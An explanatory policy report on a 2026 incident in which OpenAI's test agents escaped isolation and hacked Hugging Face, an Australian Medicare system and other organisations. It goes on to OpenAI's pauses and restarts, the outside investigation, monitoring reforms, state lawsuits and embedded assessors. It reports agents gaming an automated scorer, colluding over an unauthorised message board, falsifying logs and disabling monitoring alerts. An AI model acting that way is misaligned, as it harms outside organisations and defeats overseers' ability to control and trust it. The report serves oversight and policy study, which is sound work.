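The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its customer versions. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) lists four other services as victims.

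Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent and said it had told the police, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had reached the internet, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July the two companies compared the stolen passwords and keys each had found, and some matched. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

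OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board, but the people on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board, although colleagues had identified it a week earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

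This looks more like honest error than concealment, and the hiding model leaves out honest error. But the only account of who knew what comes from OpenAI, which was still reviewing that question when it published.

### What OpenAI stopped, and when it started again

OpenAI made every decision in this table itself, including the decision that a pause could end.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Condition for restarting | What happened |
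|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests | 5 to 7 July | Repairs to the flaws that staff had found | Agents were back on the internet within about a day |
| The research model behind the attack, and models derived from it | From late July | Case-by-case approval, under restrictions | No announced restart |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Resumed |
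| The largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence of good behaviour | Resumed under new requirements |
| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Confidence in additional safeguards | Resumed after repairs |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported on 28 September | None made public | Shelved |

The first of OpenAI's restarts went wrong the fastest. After the outage, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents reached the internet by a different route. Repairing known faults is a natural condition for restarting, but it does little to rule out undiscovered faults, which these agents were unusually good at finding.

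OpenAI controlled every copy of the research model, but shutting it down still took longer than one might expect. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. On 29 July they found another, little-used version and shut that down too. An outside overseer that ordered a shutdown would depend on the same staff and their incomplete list of versions.

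A second problem arose on the night of 6 August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next major model, according to its announcement *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, its Preparedness Framework, then required it to slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready. A White House official told reporters that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Its technical report is compatible with this and adds that a different model from the same family had regained control of an internal OpenAI service on 19 July.

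On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that score well. The pause covered only the newest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs and gathered more evidence of *alignment*, meaning that the models behave as their developer intends.

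OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, two days after repeating that it was on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, says the run restarted because the new safety and security requirements were in place. Those requirements apply to the training environment and are not evidence about how a model behaves. OpenAI did publish some evidence about Astra's behaviour. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of cases and Astra never did. But the restarted run was for future versions of Astra, and more training can change a model's behaviour, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI met the second part of its condition.

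The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra gives that worry some support. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. No public information connects this model with the restarted run. The decision also counts in OpenAI's favour, since the company acted on its own test results and held back a product it had planned to sell.

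Helen Toner welcomed the August pause. She argued that pacing AI development means giving a company enough time, voluntarily or not, to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that there was no guarantee the companies would take enough time. It also listed recent departures from OpenAI, including the heads of ethics and of safety systems. They may have left for reasons unrelated to the pause, but OpenAI was relying on its own judgement just as it lost several of the people who had been making those judgements.

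### The September pause

The next failure came about three weeks after the restart, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts its start on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the trigger to 2 September, which would fit an 11-day pause only if OpenAI waited more than two weeks to begin it. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, so for 22 days anyone relying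 on its public statements would have thought that training was still paused.

OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of agents try to escape. In these experiments, agents got out of their test environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they should not have been able to contact. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and barred internet access for frontier training. It also reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that take some effort, and the agents in July had worked for days.

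The test was still much better than the one before the 7 July restart, because OpenAI searched for unknown faults. OpenAI also responded faster to the September incident than to the July one. However, its agents found several of these weaknesses only after the largest run had restarted once, under requirements that OpenAI had considered sufficient.

Anthropic also decided for itself what to pause in July and August and when to resume. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. It halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it described on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In February it had withdrawn its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, so these pauses were voluntary, whereas OpenAI's framework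 required the slowdown on Astra.

### Six days inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, carried out the outside check on the July incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice because the earlier data had gaps. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

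They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but most joined in anyway because they thought it would help the group.

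The agreement of 29 July limited the investigation to seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the questions someone would need to answer before approving a restart: whether the safeguards worked, how far the intruders got, how well OpenAI had investigated and whether its repairs would be effective.

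The seventh question, included at OpenAI's request, was whether the test had contributed to the behaviour, and it had. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the ExploitGym programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. The question was fair, but the answer puts part of the blame on the test, while how the behaviour arose in training was outside the investigators' scope. To its credit, OpenAI examined the training itself and published the unflattering finding that serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased during one of the training runs behind the model. OpenAI thinks training had reinforced it.

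The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and questioned nine researchers. They could check some of what they received by taking 100 random messages and looking for the agents that had written them. The results suggested that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Many transcripts had gaps, so together they recorded only a little over 90% of it. The investigators could not run the main model, and they had to ask OpenAI for any data from its systems. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the model either.

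The outside assessors also had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and describing other agents' conduct too charitably, and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. Outside assessors of a large incident will probably need AI help, and in this case the only help fast enough came from the company they were assessing.

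The two accounts seem to disagree about whether agents succeeded in falsifying records of their actions. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts OpenAI saw had affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of their transcripts, all of them apparently small experiments. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not ask about this.

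OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One cut they noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the report also appears as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the United States, and a law requiring that access after severe incidents.

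METR has asked that investigators be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, they could also have a model trained without parts of that data, to see whether it behaves differently. In July they got transcripts and interviews but could do none of these things. The November 2026 agreements to place assessors inside AI companies came too late for any of OpenAI's restarts.

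### Eighty-four days to tell Australia

OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity more broadly. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In one case, OpenAI's agents gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Depending on the day in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the access and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

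Better monitoring shortens the first part of that delay, and a legal deadline for notification would shorten the second. But the deadline would run from when the company discovered the problem, and normally only the company knows when that was. An overseer with its own copy of the logs could check this.

There can be good reasons to wait a few days. Staff have to confirm what the agents did and find the right official, and OpenAI had many cases to work through at once. It told Hugging Face on the same day that it suspected a connection, although Hugging Face had already found the attack and OpenAI needed its help to confirm the link.

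The delay also affected the restart. When OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, the Australian government did not yet know that OpenAI's agents had been in a Medicare system. OpenAI itself may not have discovered this until the last three days of August. Either way, the government had no reason to ask whether the safeguards were ready, though it had an obvious interest in the answer.

### Safety cases and faster alarms

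OpenAI's reforms are meant to make stopping easier. Software now monitors tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It examines the model's internal activity, actions and written reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

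The second half-hour matters more than the first because on 27 June staff received an alert, understood a good part of it and still let the run continue. Under the new rule they would have to show that the alert was false or stop the run. The rule still depends on people following it when doing so holds up a valuable training run. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if nobody answers, and wants the most serious cases to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown.

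OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear in July. Two bodies review its safety work. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's safety leaders and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is more independent of management but still part of the same organisation.

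Another reform is to prepare a *safety case* before each frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose the claim is that no agent in the run can reach the internet for more than an hour without somebody stopping it. The evidence might include escape attempts by test agents, measurements of how often the monitors miss them and records of how quickly staff respond. The safety case would also have to list its assumptions, for example that the monitors see every action. This would give critics more specific claims to challenge than "more evidence of alignment" would. The safety case would be a much weaker check if OpenAI wrote it, judged it and kept it private.

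### What the replay can show

In August OpenAI claimed that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In October it reported a replay, in which it ran the new monitoring software on the records of the incident, and the first alert came more than 30 hours before the breach. This result is useful because a replay with no alert would have shown that the reform had failed.

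Thirty hours' warning would have been enough to protect Hugging Face, if staff had acted on it, but not to keep the agents inside OpenAI's test environment. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Thirty hours earlier, at 22:38 on 9 July, they had already had internet access for nearly two days and had broken into a program run by a customer of another company.

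The result also depends on how OpenAI prepared the monitor. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July, so July's records are not a fully independent test of it. Wijk and colleagues also found that although many of the July agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions, they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. That made them easier to catch than a model that wrote down less of what it intended would be.

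The number of false alarms also matters. Suppose 20,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them (both numbers are invented). Checking the 100 false alarms at half an hour each would take staff 50 hours. They would either pause a lot of harmless research or start dismissing alarms, as the on-call staff did with a real one in June. Replaying one incident cannot measure this problem, because the replay includes few harmless runs and does not test how tired engineers respond to alarms.

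An outside assessor could make the test more convincing by choosing incidents that OpenAI had not used to improve the monitor, mixing them with ordinary activity, and counting both misses and false alarms. Staff could take part without knowing which alarms were real. The assessor would also need to check that the monitor receives a complete record. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities at OpenAI in a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

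## State attorneys general as supervisors of OpenAI

OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart its training in 2026, but the attorneys general, or chief law officers, of California and Delaware already had some authority over the company. Their authority came from charity law, because OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation.

A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who neglect its purpose, so the state acts for the people the charity is meant to help. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises any charity that holds assets or does business in the state. OpenAI answers to both because it is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in San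 Francisco.

### The agreements of October 2025

In 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of its for-profit company. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. Under the revised plan that the attorneys general accepted in October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. The business became OpenAI Group, a *public benefit corporation*, which is a for-profit company that must consider a public mission as well as its shareholders.

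The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) noted that the two attorneys general could complicate OpenAI's restructuring or perhaps halt it. This gave them leverage, and they obtained 20 concessions, by the count in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, still thought the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but much better than the original proposal.

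Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new shares that carry votes on directors. These powers come with a special class of stock, which the foundation's board may give up.

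On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. It can demand safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The memorandum does not mention halting training. The committee oversees the development of models as well as their deployment, so a demand for safeguards could presumably include a pause in training. But the committee's exact authority depends on a board resolution of September 2024 and a contract between the foundation and the company. In September 2026, critics were still asking OpenAI to publish the terms of both. The uncertainty matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had no plans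 to release.

The state mainly gets information. The foundation must give it at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its special shares or a move out of California. The foundation must also give advance notice of material changes to the safety committee's authority. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI has to supply timely information about its operations for these meetings, but no clause sets a deadline for reporting a dangerous model or an escaped agent. The state can hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review the changes that require 21 days' notice.

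The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the attorney general reserves all his rights, so he could sue over a broken promise or use other laws. His promise not to object also depended on OpenAI disclosing all material facts, although a court might be reluctant to undo a completed restructuring. The agreement ends only if both sides agree in writing to end it.

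| Power | Who has it | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the model | OpenAI Group | The foundation can ask for access to models for its own mission |
| Running it | OpenAI Group | The foundation can replace the company's directors |
| Changing it | OpenAI Group | The safety committee can demand safeguards |
| Deciding who may use it | OpenAI Group | The safety committee can halt a release |
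| Watching it | OpenAI Group, with the safety committee reviewing its practices | California gets meetings and some notices |
| Stopping it | OpenAI Group | The safety committee can halt a release; California has to ask a court |

### Nine directors on both boards

The safety committee is only partly separate from the company it oversees. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second separate director.

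The report card is probably by EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that, according to the Economic Security Project, has asked California to revisit the agreement. It mentions a letter its authors sent to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in May 2026 about the same weakness. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent. The foundation's board can dismiss the company's directors, but nine of its eleven members would be voting on themselves and their colleagues.

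The foundation also has money at stake. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the foundation's share of the company at about 26%, then worth $130 billion. A safety decision that took 1% off the company's value would have cost the foundation $1.3 billion. The rule that directors may consider only the mission is meant to deal with this conflict of interest, but it is hard to enforce because a director who approves a launch for financial reasons can usually find a safety argument for it.

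In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said that it fully complied with its legal obligations and would continue to do so, and that many of the legal arguments in a petition against it would fail if the facts were presented fairly. The letter predates the final agreement by five months, so it is not a defense of the present boards. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would preserve the foundation's independence.

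The structure still has some advantages. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to the mission, and they know more about the company than outsiders would. Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management, although the company's board decides who qualifies. Kolter can attend all of that board's meetings.

He testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this encouraging but noted that details of when and why the delays happened were missing. The testimony is still the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers.

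The committee is probably worse at finding problems on its own. Kolter is entitled to the safety information that the company's board receives, so a warning that never reaches the board may not reach him either. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the agents' message board before the attack. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. But the memorandum entitles the foundation to use the company's staff and technology for free, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement between the two over what the foundation reasonably needs. If the committee is short of staff, it is probably because the foundation has not insisted on more.

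### California sues

Besides the memorandum, Bonta could use laws such as SB 53, which can penalise OpenAI for breaking its own published safety framework. This gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework for SB 53, which Not For Private Gain described as a watered-down version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that mostly covers models released outside the company.

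In 2025, when Bonta was worried about ChatGPT's effect on teenagers, he told The San Francisco Standard that he cared about the outcome and left "the how" to OpenAI. By November 2026, he wanted a judge to decide part of how OpenAI would achieve it. He opened a formal investigation that September, issued a subpoena around the end of the month, and sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The defendants are OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, which was meant to be the first check on the company.

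International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports two claims by the state against OpenAI. The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by allowing agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community, because its danger outweighs its social value. No court had ruled on either claim as of mid-November.

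OpenAI reportedly admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. OpenAI can't easily dispute the number if it came from the company, but the number depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

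The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It refers to the June intrusion into Australian government systems as well. Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, which supports the company's claim to have been open but also means that the state has had to rely on what OpenAI chose to reveal.

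Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It told Myrow, for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), that it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Both accounts could be true, because a subpoena may demand documents that a company would choose not to share in a briefing. But the state had been entitled to quarterly meetings for a year and still said it did not know the extent of the problem.

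OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own models, which is a reason to investigate them too but does not settle whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

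California has a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI. AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a projected surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This did not stop Attorney General Rob Bonta from suing the company.

### What California and Florida want

California is seeking injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might instead count every misleading statement or affected user and reach a far larger sum.

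An injunction could therefore matter more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that it would force OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The main press reports on the complaint don't mention a request for a court-appointed monitor, a limit on training or handing operation of the models to someone else. The injunction they describe would leave OpenAI running its own models.

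Florida wants to go further and have a court bar OpenAI and Sam Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The Florida Attorney General sued in June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The complaint refers to two shootings whose alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged both alleged gunmen to seek real-world support and that it had cooperated with law enforcement, Action News Jax reported.

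The order Florida requests would restrict the development of models, although the alleged harm came from a released product. An outsider might gain a real share of the power to change a model, depending on who supplied the guardrails and what those guardrails could block. OpenAI would probably object that a Florida court should not decide how a San Francisco company trains models for the whole country.

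### What a court-appointed monitor could do

If California won an injunction against OpenAI, the judge would need to know whether the company was obeying it. American courts sometimes appoint a *monitor* for this, an independent person or firm that checks compliance and reports to the judge, usually at the company's expense. The court's order determines what the monitor can access, which can include documents, staff and computer systems. A monitor does not run the business, but a court can also appoint a *receiver* to take charge of a company's property or operations. This is closer to a step-in right, although a receiver at OpenAI would still need the company's engineers.

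Suppose a judge had ordered OpenAI to keep its test agents off the internet and had appointed a monitor by May 2026. The monitor could have questioned the staff who saw agents online in late May, found that the isolation was failing and told the judge. About six weeks passed between that first warning and the attack on Hugging Face, perhaps enough time for a hearing. A monitor who noticed nothing until the agents got out again on 8 July would have had three days to persuade OpenAI or obtain an emergency order. OpenAI's staff would still have had to carry out the order.

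In the hiding model, a monitor with direct access to the logs would increase *p*, the chance of discovery. The injunction would increase *F*, the size of the sanction, because disobeying it is contempt of court, which a judge can punish with fines that mount until the company complies. It might also increase *q*, the chance of a sanction, because a judge does not depend on OpenAI's models as a government department might. However, the order would have to be specific, because OpenAI and the monitor could argue for months about a requirement for "adequate" safeguards. But if it prescribed a particular monitoring tool, that tool might soon be obsolete.

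The lawsuit could also reveal more about what happened, even if the judge never appoints a monitor. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that *discovery*, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, might produce a fuller account of the incident. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. But as Myrow pointed out, the public may not see much if the case settles before trial. A settlement could put a monitor in place sooner than a trial would, but it would end discovery, and the monitor's reports might stay confidential.

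## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

On 16 November 2026, the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside it to assess its models. No court had ordered this. In an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to admitting embedded assessors, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal systems. In October, METR said such access would ideally let outsiders see as much of the company's code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions, including the code that trains the models, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported.

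OpenAI made a second, weaker promise on 29 September, when President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and has no legal force. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. An auditor who read OpenAI's safety documents and interviewed a few managers might satisfy that promise, but not Altman's. In November OpenAI cited the accord and left out Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the pledge.

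OpenAI had also started to set its own terms. Ten days after Altman's pledge, it published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the assessments (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but there is less reason to wait when assessors find that a model deceives its users.

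### Why test a model before it is finished?

Outside evaluators have usually worked on a finished model shortly before its release. Some got no access before release, some got less than a week, and a few got more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against the people who build them, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, and gives three reasons.

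One reason for outside assessors to work inside AI companies is that a company uses a model internally long before the public can, and the model could do serious damage in that time, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Another is that the danger depends on the company as well as the model. Testing a finished model does not show whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs, or what staff do when an alarm goes off.

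The third reason is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in every test. In an invented example, a model tries to disable a monitor in 4% of runs early in training and in none of the final tests. Either training removed the behaviour or the model learned to recognise tests. An assessor who has only the finished model will struggle to tell which, but one who also has the *checkpoints*, the versions saved during training, can find out when the attempts stopped and whether the training had been rewarding them.

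Apollo Research calls this kind of study a *training-run assessment*. Besides the checkpoints, assessors examine the tasks the model trained on, its attempts at them, the reward signals and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo intends to do these assessments itself, so it stands to gain if companies accept the argument for them. But the Hugging Face attack supports that argument, because a test just before release would never have covered a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

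### The four AI Assurance Levels

"Independent assessment" can mean spending a few days with a finished model or months inside a company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit would know how much confidence it deserves.

They considered AAL-1 the best practice of the time and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-1, auditors mostly examine one system and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. Two higher levels are not yet feasible: AAL-3, at which auditors would take still less for granted, and AAL-4, which would rule out serious deception.

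The proposal also sets conditions that apply at every level. Auditors should choose their own criteria and be able to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. They should disclose financial ties, and people who move between auditing and the AI industry should wait out a cooling-off period. A conclusion should lapse when its assumptions stop being true, which could happen within days for a model still in training.

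Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce were among the paper's co-authors, although it says that co-authors need not agree with all of it. So three of the four organisations that signed with OpenAI in November had staff who knew this standard well.

### What each assessor will do at OpenAI

The fourth organisation is Goodfire, a company that works on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The table draws on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, press reports and the assessors' announcements.

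| Assessor | Task | Access | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Test whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Six people for four months | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; later, test its monitors | Checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records for that run | Not reported | After redactions |
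| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety-case documents | Six weeks from early December | A report after redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment | "Deep access" to models and systems, not defined further | Not reported | Findings as the work goes on |

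Of the outside assessors, METR has the most freedom within its limits. OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities for the run it studies and can do follow-up experiments. But METR can study only one run, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The agreement to test OpenAI's monitors is only preliminary.

Goodfire's work is the least like oversight. It is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it does less to help outsiders tell whether OpenAI is being truthful about the models.

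Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check whether OpenAI's tests catch models that deceive, manipulate or *reward hack* (get a high score without doing the task). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's staff will see at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but cannot publish their findings about it. This restriction is awkward because internal models are the main reason for putting assessors inside the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the full findings.

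Together, the four agreements probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2, though none matches an assurance level exactly. The assessors see the kind of non-public material that AAL-2 calls for, but no agreement covers risks across the whole company, and the assessors still depend on OpenAI for much of what they learn.

Still, this effort is much larger than the pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI. Assuming everyone works full time, the pilot took six person-weeks, while Apollo's six people will put in about 104.

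### How a finding gets from Apollo to the public

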